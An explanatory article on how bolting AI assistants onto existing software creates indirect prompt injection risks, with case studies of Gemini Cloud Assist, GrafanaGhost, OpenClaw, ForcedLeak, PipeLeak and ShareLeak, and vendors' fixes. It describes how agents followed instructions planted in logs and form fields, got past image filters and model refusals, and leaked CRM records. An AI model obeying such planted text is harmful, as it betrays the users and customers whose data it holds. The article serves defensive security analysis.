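# How adding an AI assistant changes the threat model of existing software

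## What changes when software that stores text gains an assistant that acts on it

Much business software exists to store text that other people wrote. A help desk stores customers' complaints, a sales system stores what visitors type into a contact form, and a server's logs contain fragments of the requests it receives. The designers of these products planned security on the assumption that a person would read the text or that ordinary code would sort and display it. "Existing software", or legacy software, means products of this kind that engineers designed before they contained an AI assistant.

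Many vendors of software that stores text have added an assistant, a language model built into or connected to the product that answers questions about its data or carries out tasks. The stored text stays the same, but the model can mistake a sentence in a complaint for an instruction, and the assistant often has the means to carry it out. Anyone who can write to the system may therefore be able to steer the assistant.

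Security engineers examine changes like this with a threat model, a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what its makers do about each threat. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the work to asking what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

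### A ticket system without an assistant

In an invented example, a customer contacts a small company's support desk through a web form. A program on the company's server saves the form's contents to a database as a ticket. A support worker opens the ticket in a browser, looks up the customer's account in a second database, and answers by email.

Engineers usually begin by drawing a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, uses a circle for a running program, two parallel lines for a data store, a rectangle for a person or outside service, and an arrow for data in motion. A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. The obvious boundary in the ticket system runs between the customer and the server, since anybody can be a customer. According to Microsoft's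 *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, data that crosses such a boundary may need checking before the system uses it, and some should be blocked.

The team can use the diagram to look for threats, with help from a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six kinds. A ticket might contain characters that the database would read as part of a command, or markup that the worker's browser would run. One customer might open another's ticket. These problems have well-known technical remedies. A customer might also lie to get somebody else's address from the worker. The company relies on training and the worker's judgment to guard against that.

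Hernan and colleagues say that every data store on the diagram needs a reader and a writer. In their worked example, a company collects sales figures in a database, and the first draft of the diagram shows nobody reading them. They write that the reader is in scope for security, even if a designer might call it out of scope. In the ticket system, the reader is a support worker. Much of the design depends on this, because it is why the company can accept free text from strangers.

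### The same system with an assistant

Now the company connects an assistant, which adds one circle and a few arrows to the diagram. A worker can ask which open tickets mention late deliveries, and the assistant searches the tickets, looks up the accounts, drafts replies and perhaps sends them.

Before the assistant was added, only the company's staff and its own code could tell the system what to do. Now anyone who can write in a field that the assistant reads could give it instructions, whether that field holds the complaint, the subject line or the customer's name. The checks at the web form's trust boundary still work, but they look for database commands and browser markup, so they let through instructions written in ordinary English.

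Reading text also becomes more dangerous, because the assistant can act on what it reads. A database only stores a support ticket, and a worker can think about the request before acting on it. An assistant may act on a request without that check, so if the company gave it access to every account, a stranger's ticket could affect any of them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar scenario. An organization lets an agent (an assistant that chooses and carries out actions, often in several steps) sort its support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then reaches account-management functions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component,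 but the excessive permissions would be just as useful to someone who got in through a ticket.

An assistant also adds outbound channels, routes by which data or an effect leaves the system. The old ticket system had one that mattered, the worker's email, and a person wrote each message. An assistant may send email itself, post a comment that outsiders can see, or include an image in its answer that the worker's browser then requests from an outside server. The original product's designers had little reason to think that displaying an answer could leak data.

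The last change is that an attack can take effect long after it is planted. Planted text can lie in the database for weeks until an employee doing ordinary work asks a question and the search happens to bring up the ticket containing it. The attacker does not need to be connected at that moment. Investigators may also have trouble afterwards. ASD's ACSC warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate.

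In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in data that a model later reads and follows. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early discussion mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) examined attacks by third parties. It demonstrated them on Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, and on code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. Bing's browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that the user could not see still affected the model. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and pointed out that the tools that make an assistant useful also give a manipulated model a way to send data back to the attacker. It treated assistants that can read email, access personal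 data and send mail mostly as a future concern, but they are now ordinary products.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer at a company called Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The operators also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which contained the billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote it.

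A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate permissions and ends up using them for someone who lacks them. Hardy writes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but "it became wrong when we added home files license". To foresee this, someone would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, accepting text from strangers into the ticket database was a sound decision, but it became doubtful when the company gave an assistant that reads the text permission to look up accounts and send mail.

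Hernan and colleagues write that threats often appear only when engineers join systems together, because joining them breaks the assumptions each part depends on.

### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely continuation. When the worker asks about late deliveries, the software around the model builds that sequence from the company's standing instructions, the worker's question and the text of the tickets that the search found. All the tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, which lets them influence one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes that this mechanism has no built-in way to distinguish an instruction to execute from data to consider.

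Developers add markers to the sequence to show where the user's words stop and a retrieved document starts, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others. This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

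*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence on why the labels fall short. To measure whom a model takes to be speaking, the researchers wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only what the label contributed. When run on injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated and largely disregarded its actual label. This suggests that the model internally represents text that sounds like the user in much the same way as text labeled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The classifiers' readings are indirect evidence, but they predicted the outcome before the model produced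 any output.

In the ticket system, the assistant may therefore treat a ticket phrased like a colleague's request as having some of a colleague's authority, however the software labels it.

### How output becomes action

A model also produces only text, and other software has to turn that text into an email or a database search. A tool is a function that the model can call. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description. When the model's output contains a properly formed request for one of them, with the details filled in, an ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the sequence of tokens. The model then continues from there. Without tools, the user has to carry out the model's suggested steps one at a time (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). That is slow, but a person sees each step before it happens. Tool results also go into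 the same sequence as everything else, so planted text can get in with each lookup.

Developers once had to build these connections separately for each product. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for them. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) traces a request along the chain. The user's application passes the input to the model, which writes a structured request. A client library translates the request into the protocol's format and sends it to an MCP server, which matches it to a registered tool. The tool runs, and its result travels back the same way.

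Much of that chain's safety depends on whoever builds it. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It adds that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation as saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". According to the agency, many implementations omit authentication entirely, and a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without further approval.

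None of this has slowed adoption. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and announces a new version with stricter authorization. The protocol lets people connect existing software to an assistant without the original vendor's involvement. For example, someone can write a connector that lets an assistant read a ten-year-old ticket database, even though the database's designers never considered such a reader.

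### Earlier cases in which text turned into commands

In the 1960s, a caller who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an American pay phone could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could always find another trick because voices and control signals used the same channel. The telephone industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) uses this story to introduce the same problem in language models. Three later cases are closer to the ticket system, and engineers fixed them in different ways.

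Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting the user's words into a command. If those words contain SQL syntax, the database parses them as part of the command, so an attacker can use a search box to read or change the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterized queries solved it. The program first fixes the structure of the query, with empty slots, and then supplies the user's words as values. The database has already parsed the command by then, so nothing in the values can alter it.

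Stored cross-site scripting targets the reader's browser. A customer submits a ticket containing markup, the system saves it, and a worker later opens the page. The browser cannot distinguish the company's markup from the customer's, so it runs both with the worker's login. This is the older attack most similar to indirect prompt injection, because the text sits in storage until someone opens it and then takes effect with that person's permissions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) credits output encoding and content security policies with containing stored cross-site scripting. Output encoding replaces characters that have a meaning in markup with harmless equivalents, and a content security policy specifies where executable content may come from.

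Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write logs. Log4j had a feature called message lookups, which replaced expressions of a certain form in a logged message with values that it looked up, if necessary on another server. Where lookups were enabled, an attacker who could control the content of a log message could make the server load and run code from a machine the attacker chose. The advisory *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), named for its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rated the flaw critical. Programmers had been logging names and web requests from strangers for decades, reasonably believing that this only stored the text.

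Apache repaired Log4j by disabling the lookups rather than by teaching the software to recognize bad messages. Version 2.15 switched lookups off by default. Days later, version 2.16 removed them from messages altogether and disabled by default JNDI, the Java interface through which they had reached other servers, as The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reported. In its published threat model, Apache also treats Log4j's configuration files as safe input under the programmer's control, and does not count it as a vulnerability if somebody who can edit them can run code. A vendor cannot pick out any part of a language model's input and say just as firmly that nothing written there will ever act as a command.

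### Whether prompt injection can have the same kind of fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. People with a background in web security tend to equate the two and expect a similar cure, a comparison he considers dangerous. He grants that the attacks look alike. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, for example, a candidate can hide a sentence in a CV asking for approval, and the model can treat it as an instruction. But a database already distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce,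 and filters, training and labels all try to add one.

The NCSC prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's compiler, for example, needed a way to use the invoker's authority for the invoker's file and its own authority for its own file. With a language model, the NCSC argues, designers should assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and plan for the damage. In the worst case, an injection does as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

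Prompt injection resembles older attacks such as SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from those older cases that structural changes succeeded where attempts to recognize malicious input failed. They also agree with the NCSC on how prompt injection differs. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from values, but natural language has no grammar that would allow this.

A further difficulty would remain even with a better parser. A parameter in a database query can affect which rows come back, but never what the query does. A summary of a support ticket, however, has to depend on what the customer asks for. If a customer asks for a refund and a call on Tuesday, a useful assistant reports both requests and may well add the call to the calendar. The customer's message is therefore both data for the summary and a reason to act. Whether the assistant should act depends on what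 that customer is entitled to, which cannot be determined from the message alone.

The measurements so far fit the NCSC's view. A parameterized query is as strong on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with a hundred. Changes to model architecture have helped but haven't solved the problem. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave data a different internal representation from instructions, which cut attack success from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one benchmark but only from 45 to 36 percent on another. David C words "never" as a forecast, and the technology is still young. It seems safe to say that nobody has yet shown a fix inside the model that works like a parameterized query.

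Log4Shell may be the better guide when deciding whether to add an assistant. Its fix removed the ability to act on logged text, and the same kind of fix is available for language models today. An assistant with no tools and no outbound channel can still give a misleading summary of a ticket, but it cannot mail the customer list to anyone. However, few programs probably needed lookups inside log messages, whereas acting on what text says is a large part of why companies buy assistants. Realistically, then, they must choose how much ability to remove and which actions ordinary code outside the model should control. Both David C and Narisetty and colleagues recommend controls of that sort.

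Even a complete fix for prompt injection would leave other security problems. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that web applications still had trouble with logins, sessions and access rights after parameterized queries became standard. It predicts the same for agents, because an assistant with too much access is a problem even if nobody plants an instruction.

The history of SQL injection also suggests how long better defences might take to arrive. According to David C, attackers were using it in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites were built around databases but few of them had defended themselves. Better defaults came after about a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen as developers add generative AI to most applications. His comparison may be a little optimistic, because web developers had a complete fix available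 once they were willing to adopt it.

### Five facts about each case

Disclosures of these flaws differ a great deal in style and detail, and vendors often describe them in terms of the bug they patched. Five facts make the cases comparable. Here they are for the ticket system, on the assumption that a planted ticket has led the assistant to mail out customer records:

- **Who could write the text:** anyone who could open the company's web form.
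- **What brought it before the model:** a worker's question about open tickets, which made the assistant search them.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** look up any customer's account and send email.
- **How the effect left the system:** in an email to an outside address.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** accepting free text from strangers, on the understanding that only support staff would read it.

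## Logs and dashboards explained by an assistant: Google Cloud and Grafana

A server's log records what the server did and what it received. For each web request, it usually includes the time, the page requested, and a field called User-Agent, in which the visitor's browser identifies itself. The sender's software fills in that field and nobody verifies it, so it can contain almost any text.

For decades, text that outsiders put in logs did little harm, because an engineer who finds a strange sentence in place of a browser's name can tell that an outsider wrote it. Log4Shell was an exception until Apache removed the feature behind it. An assistant that explains logs brings back some of the danger, even if it only summarizes them.

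### A phishing link in a log summary

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and storage, has an assistant called Gemini Cloud Assist. An engineer looking at a log can click "Explain this log entry" or ask a broader question, such as why an app fails for only some users. For broader questions, the assistant looks for the relevant logs. Researchers at the security company Tenable noticed that its summaries drew on the raw log text, which includes whatever strangers have sent.

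In *The Trifecta* (2025), Tenable's researchers describe setting up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that starts when a web request arrives. They sent it a request with instructions in the User-Agent field, which required no login. Google's logging service stored the field as it would any other. Acting as the engineer, the researchers then asked the assistant about the logs. The summary repeated their message and included a phishing link, which leads to a page that poses as a genuine one to collect passwords. The engineer could see the log text that had caused this only by expanding a section called "Additional prompt details".

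The link would probably have fooled nobody in the raw log, but in the summary it looked like advice from Google's own assistant. The person reading it was trying to solve a problem, and their password might give control of a company's servers.

- **Who could write the text:** anyone who could send a request to one of the customer's public-facing services.
- **What brought it before the model:** an engineer's click on the button, or a question that made the assistant look at logs.
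- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read logs, and query other Google Cloud services about the customer's resources, their performance and recommended changes.
- **How the effect left the system:** through a link in the summary, which the engineer had to click.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** recording the User-Agent field as it arrived, for engineers to read.

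Tenable demonstrated the link but not any use of the assistant's access to other cloud services, which might allow a worse attack. In Tenable's scenario for such an attack, planted text tells the assistant to look up the customer's public assets or badly configured access rights and put the results into a link. Tenable writes that this "should be possible" because the assistant has permission to query assets, but does not report trying it. The post's full title describes private data leaving through all three Gemini flaws it covers, but Tenable's test did not show that happening through this one.

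The attack could still have reached a great many customers. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that could log a stranger's request, and notes that an attacker could have sent the same text to all of them without choosing a target.

Liv Matan, who found the flaw, also looked at Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Copilot. In the conference talk *Read Between The Logs* (2025), Matan judged that it did not yet seem mature enough to be susceptible. If "mature" means capable, Microsoft's customers were safe because the assistant could do less, and that protection disappears as the product improves.

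### What Google changed

Tenable reported the flaw on December 19, 2024. Google confirmed it two weeks later and said on March 5, 2025 that it had been fixed. Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the risk as medium and states that log summaries no longer render hyperlinks. Any link the model writes now appears as plain text that the engineer cannot click.

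As published, this fix doesn't change how the model reads logs. Text in a User-Agent field can still influence the summary, and an engineer can still copy an address into a browser, though the full address gives them a chance to notice where it leads. The fix's great advantage is that ordinary code carries it out, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack and works however persuasively an attacker phrases the planted text.

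Deleting suspicious text from the logs would have been a poor solution for Google. Companies keep logs partly as evidence, and after a break-in, investigators most want to see the strange requests.

### Why displaying an answer can send data out

Many assistants format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which a few punctuation marks turn text into a heading, a link or an image. The model produces only text, which the software that displays the answer converts into part of a web page. The user's browser then does whatever the page requires.

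A web address can carry data. The address of a search results page, for example, usually contains the search terms. If a model writes a link whose address includes a customer's name, the browser sends that name to the server when the user clicks, and the server's owner can read it. An image can send the name without a click, because the browser normally requests the image in order to display the answer. The request sends the name even if the server returns no image.

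An assistant with no permission to send anything can still send data out through the display software and the user's browser. Security reviewers can easily overlook this channel because the assistant's tools may all be read-only, with no email sender or upload function among them. A data-flow diagram of such a system needs an arrow from the browser to every outside server that an answer might name.

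Tenable writes that "every output mechanism becomes a potential exfiltration vector", meaning a possible route for removing data without authorization. Google appears to take a similar view, since Tenable found that it filtered or restricted images and links in Gemini's answers and sent some links through a Google address.

### GrafanaGhost

Grafana is an open-source program that draws charts and dashboards from telemetry, the records that running software produces about itself, such as logs, error reports, metrics and alerts. Many companies also use it to display financial figures and customer records. Grafana Labs, which develops it, offers an assistant that answers questions about this data and helps manage dashboards.

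In April 2026 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, announced a flaw it named GrafanaGhost. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attack starts when an outsider crafts a web address that ends up in a log, along with instructions for the assistant. When the assistant processes the instructions, it tries to display an image from the outsider's server. The image's address contains some of the targeted company's data, so requesting the image sends that data to the outsider.

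Grafana blocked images from outside servers, and the model refused the Noma researchers' first attempts because it detected planted instructions. The researchers got past both defenses. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026), the code that checked image addresses mistook some external addresses for internal ones, while the browser treated them as external and sent the request outside. The researchers also found wording that led the model to treat the planted instructions as legitimate.

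Accounts of GrafanaGhost differ on where the planted text was. In CyberScoop's account and Grafana's statement, the attack starts with logs. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* also mentions a location in the application's data store where prompts would be saved, and a daily.dev summary of a Dark Reading article refers to web pages that the attacker controls. The five facts below follow the version with logs.

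- **Who could write the text:** according to Noma, an outsider without a login.
- **What brought it before the model:** a user's work with log entries, although the two companies disagree about how much the user had to do.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** read whatever that user could read in Grafana, and create or change resources in the user's name.
- **How the effect left the system:** in the address of an image that the user's browser requested.
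- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** keeping strangers' web requests in logs, on the understanding that staff would look at them and ordinary code would chart them.

Grafana Labs' *Your data and security*, the product's current documentation, says that the assistant inherits the permissions of the person using it, so it cannot open any dashboard that person can't. The documentation also says that the assistant is off by default.

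Having the assistant inherit its user's permissions stops a junior employee from using it to see restricted data, but gives much less protection against planted text. If a senior engineer's assistant follows an outsider's instructions, it does so with the senior engineer's access, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Investigators might also struggle to reconstruct what happened because, according to the documentation, the assistant acts under the user's identity, Grafana Cloud has no separate audit log for it, and the audit logs omit full chat transcripts.

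Grafana Labs fixed the image renderer in its Markdown component. Like Google's published fix, this one changed how answers are displayed. Two pieces of software had interpreted the same address differently, which is a conventional flaw that engineers know how to correct.

### The dispute over how much the user had to do

Noma said it had achieved "automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction". Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" and consider it especially serious because victims cannot protect themselves by being careful.

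Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, rejected that description. In a statement quoted in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, he says the attack could succeed only if a user repeatedly told the assistant to carry out the planted instructions after it had pointed them out. He accepts that the report exposed a flaw in the image renderer but says there was no reasonable way to exploit it. He adds that nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and that no data leaked from Grafana Cloud.

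According to the daily.dev summary, Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran without any warning that the user could see. It agrees that the attack had not been seen in the wild, as Underhill (2026) reports in *GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*. The two companies seem to have worked together well on the repair, which Noma publicly praised.

Part of the disagreement is over what Noma means by "zero interaction". SecurityWeek says the attack happens when a user interacts with a log entry, so somebody has to be using Grafana, and the phrase is an overstatement if taken literally. Noma may mean that reading logs in the ordinary way is enough, so the victim makes no mistake and clicks on nothing suspicious.

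Grafana and Noma disagree about whether the assistant warned the user. This is a question of fact, and both companies may be describing something they saw. Grafana's account fits a model that recognizes planted instructions and objects to them, as this one did at first, while Noma's fits a model that accepts them once they are reworded. A model can also respond differently to the same text on different occasions. It would help a great deal to know how many attempts succeeded and how many user prompts each took, but neither company's quoted statements include those numbers.

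Outside experts also disagree. Bradley Smith, deputy chief information security officer at the security company BeyondTrust, told Hackread that the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies. He considers the threat real but says it depends on the installation, including whether the AI features are on and whether the company restricts outgoing connections. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, said in April that the technique required no user interaction, but a month later he wrote in *The Ghost in Your AI Stack* (2026) that Grafana was right about the user's role.

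On Grafana's account, the last defense was a person who read a warning and could stop. Varadarajan argued that this should not reassure anyone for long, because he expects that defense to weaken as vendors let assistants do more without asking. He sells a product for detecting such attacks, but his argument does not depend on that and applies to any system whose safety relies on a user's attention.

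Sasi Levi, who leads vulnerability research at Noma, told CyberScoop that without monitoring designed for AI the attack would be "effectively invisible", because the outgoing request looks like normal behavior by the assistant. This is plausible for someone watching Grafana itself, but the request still has to cross the company's network to an unfamiliar server. In TechNadu's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Exfiltrates Sensitive Grafana Business Data via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Smith recommends filters that block or flag such requests from both Grafana servers and users' browsers, and a content security policy that limits images to known sources. A company with those controls would have had a fair chance of stopping the leak even if it knew nothing about prompt injection.

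The evidence suggests that an outsider's text could reach the assistant and that the image renderer could send data out. It is still disputed how readily the assistant would follow that text and send data through the renderer in an ordinary user's session.

### OpenClaw, an agent that reads its own logs

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email, messaging apps, cloud accounts and command line. It was an AI product from the start, not existing software with an assistant added later, but it followed the old convention of logging what outsiders sent.

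Staff at the security company Eye Security found the problem by accident. They had installed OpenClaw on a spare computer, had trouble configuring it, and asked the agent for help, which it gave by reading its own logs. When the staff read the same logs, they found thousands of warnings, some containing User-Agent values from outside. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that when a connection closed early, the program logged two such fields unfiltered, with room for almost 14,800 characters in total, or several pages of text. Anyone who could reach the program over the internet could write to these fields without logging in, and Eye Security cites data suggesting that more than 10,000 installations were reachable.

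The older design decision was therefore the same as Google's, and the model would read the text when a user asked for help with debugging. The agent had far wider permissions than an assistant that explains logs, and it could send data out through any account its owner had connected.

In the tests, nothing left the system. The agent read the planted text, warned the user about a possible prompt injection and did not act on it. Eye Security reported that it could not reliably make the agent obey, but still considered the flaw worth fixing because a determined attacker with that much room could try more convincing text. A refusal in one company's sandbox is only weak evidence of safety, and researchers have since measured more systematically how often models obey instructions planted in logs.

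The project's maintainers rated the severity as low, and the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to the advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), they fixed it in version 2026.2.13, released in February 2026, by having OpenClaw remove control and formatting characters from the recorded values and shorten them. This leaves an attacker much less room and makes it harder to disguise planted text as a separate log entry, but it cannot remove an instruction written in a short, ordinary sentence.

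Eye Security had also suggested a more thorough remedy, designing agents not to read raw logs that contain untrusted text. OpenClaw would then lose a useful ability, since it had consistently worked out from logs what its owners had misconfigured. In Eye Security's shorter account, *Log poisoning in AI agents*, Kerkhofs (2026) observes that logs are "no longer just diagnostic artifacts" once they can influence what an agent does.

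In their advisory, the maintainers tell users to treat logs as untrusted input when an AI helps with debugging, and not to let the AI automatically carry out instructions derived from them. The second recommendation is hard to follow strictly, because debugging mostly means acting on what is in the logs. It is even harder to follow with coding agents, which people connect to error reports so that the agents will fix the errors.

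## Sales forms read by an assistant: Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio

In sales, a lead is a person or company that might buy something. Companies collect leads through forms on their websites or at trade shows, where visitors enter their name, employer, email address and what they are looking for. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a company's customers, contacts and pending deals. It calls its version of the form Web-to-Lead. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* mentions conference attendees among the people who fill it in. Each submission goes straight into the CRM as a new record.

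The form has to be open to strangers because a sales team wants to hear from them. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces a report in which Noma Security, the company that found GrafanaGhost, lists the form's field limits. The name, company and email fields hold between 40 and 80 characters each, while the Description field holds 42,000, or roughly 7,000 words.

That generous limit used to pose very little risk to Salesforce's customers. A prospect could explain a complicated project, and a salesperson could delete pages of nonsense. Attackers had used free-text fields of this kind before, as Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) points out in comparing the new attack with cross-site scripting. Engineers already knew how to contain that threat, so the main remaining risk was that a salesperson might believe a lie.

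### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with CRM data. Noma found that a stranger could use the lead form to make such an agent leak that data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and scored it 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the initial score as 9.1.

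The researchers began the attack by submitting a form with instructions in the Description field. Salesforce stored the instructions with the rest of the lead, and nothing more happened until an employee wanted to deal with that lead.

Noma wrote the employee's request to the agent as a salesperson plausibly might: look at the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The planted text consisted largely of questions, so the agent had an employee's instruction to answer them. It queried the CRM records and collected other people's email addresses, although a human assistant with the same task would probably have stopped when a stranger asked for them.

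Noma blames this partly on loose limits on what the agent would discuss, because in an early test it answered a general-knowledge question unrelated to sales. Stricter limits might not have helped much, since answering questions about leads is a normal part of a sales agent's job.

To get the leads' email addresses out, the attack used the same method as GrafanaGhost. The agent's answer included an image whose web address contained the data. Salesforce tried to prevent this with a content security policy that let the browser load images only from an allowlist of permitted domains, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5, and the browser sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

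The browser enforced the policy correctly, because an allowlist identifies a domain by its name, which stays the same when somebody else buys it. Before Salesforce added agents, the lapsed registration probably mattered less, because the domain's new owner would have needed some way to make a Salesforce page request an image whose URL contained customer data.

- **Who could write the text:** anyone who could open the company's lead form.
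- **What brought it before the model:** an employee's request to deal with that lead.
- **What the assistant had permission to do:** query CRM records, including other leads, and give answers that could contain images.
- **How the effect left the system:** in the address of an image that the employee's browser requested from an allowlisted domain.
- **Which older design decision had been safe until then:** accepting long free text from strangers, for salespeople to read.

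### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs on September 8, and Noma published its findings on September 25. Salesforce also secured the expired domain again and, according to the software developer Simon Willison, audited and corrected the rest of the allowlist.

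Under Trusted URLs, administrators list the outside addresses their agents may use. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, the control prevents agents from generating or calling any others. Similarly, Agentforce Coworker, a newer product, redacts web addresses by default until an administrator adds them, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

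Like Google's fix for log summaries, this one doesn't rely on the model to recognize an attack. It is also strictest by default. But administrators must add every outside domain that their agents need or risk disrupting the service. Some may be tempted to save time with broad entries, but PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* warns against any pattern that would allow sites hosting content from users or other untrusted sources.

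Trusted URLs does nothing about instructions already in the database, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting. A lead planted in August could still steer an agent in October, although the agent could no longer send data through an unapproved link.

Noma also wrote that the theft would have been impossible without a way past the content security policy. That was true of its attack, which sent the data out through an image. The policy does not control email, so an agent that can send email has another way to get data out.

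### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

On April 15, 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two attacks in which agents used their own email tools to send out stolen data. Capsule sells software that checks what agents are about to do.

The first, PipeLeak, starts with a Salesforce lead form, as ForcedLeak did. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), when an employee asks an Agentforce agent to review a lead, the agent follows the instructions in the lead as though they were part of the task. It retrieves lead records and emails them to an outsider.

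A single form submission could extract many records. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, says in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) that his team never reached a limit: "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM." The employee saw no sign that anything had left the company. Capsule says PipeLeak worked despite the ForcedLeak fix, which controls the web addresses an agent can use but not its email tool.

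ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own agents. A company can set up an agent that starts work whenever somebody submits a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. Capsule's researchers filled a public comment field with text that imitated the system's instructions to the model. According to Capsule, Copilot Studio added this text to the agent's real instructions without sanitizing it first. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to an outside address through Outlook.

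| | PipeLeak | ShareLeak |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could write the text** | Anyone who could open the lead form | Anyone who could open the SharePoint form |
| **What brought it before the model** | An employee's request to review the lead | The submission itself, which started the agent |
| **What the assistant had permission to do** | Retrieve lead records in bulk and send email | Read connected SharePoint lists and send email through Outlook |
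| **How the effect left the system** | In an email to an outside address | In an email to an outside address |
| **Which older design decision had been safe until then** | Accepting long free text from strangers, for salespeople to read | Accepting free-text comments from strangers, for staff to read |

ShareLeak needed even less from its victims than the Salesforce attacks did. STAR Labs' entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists it as requiring no privileges and no user interaction. When an agent starts automatically, a stranger can choose when the attack happens instead of waiting for an employee to ask a question.

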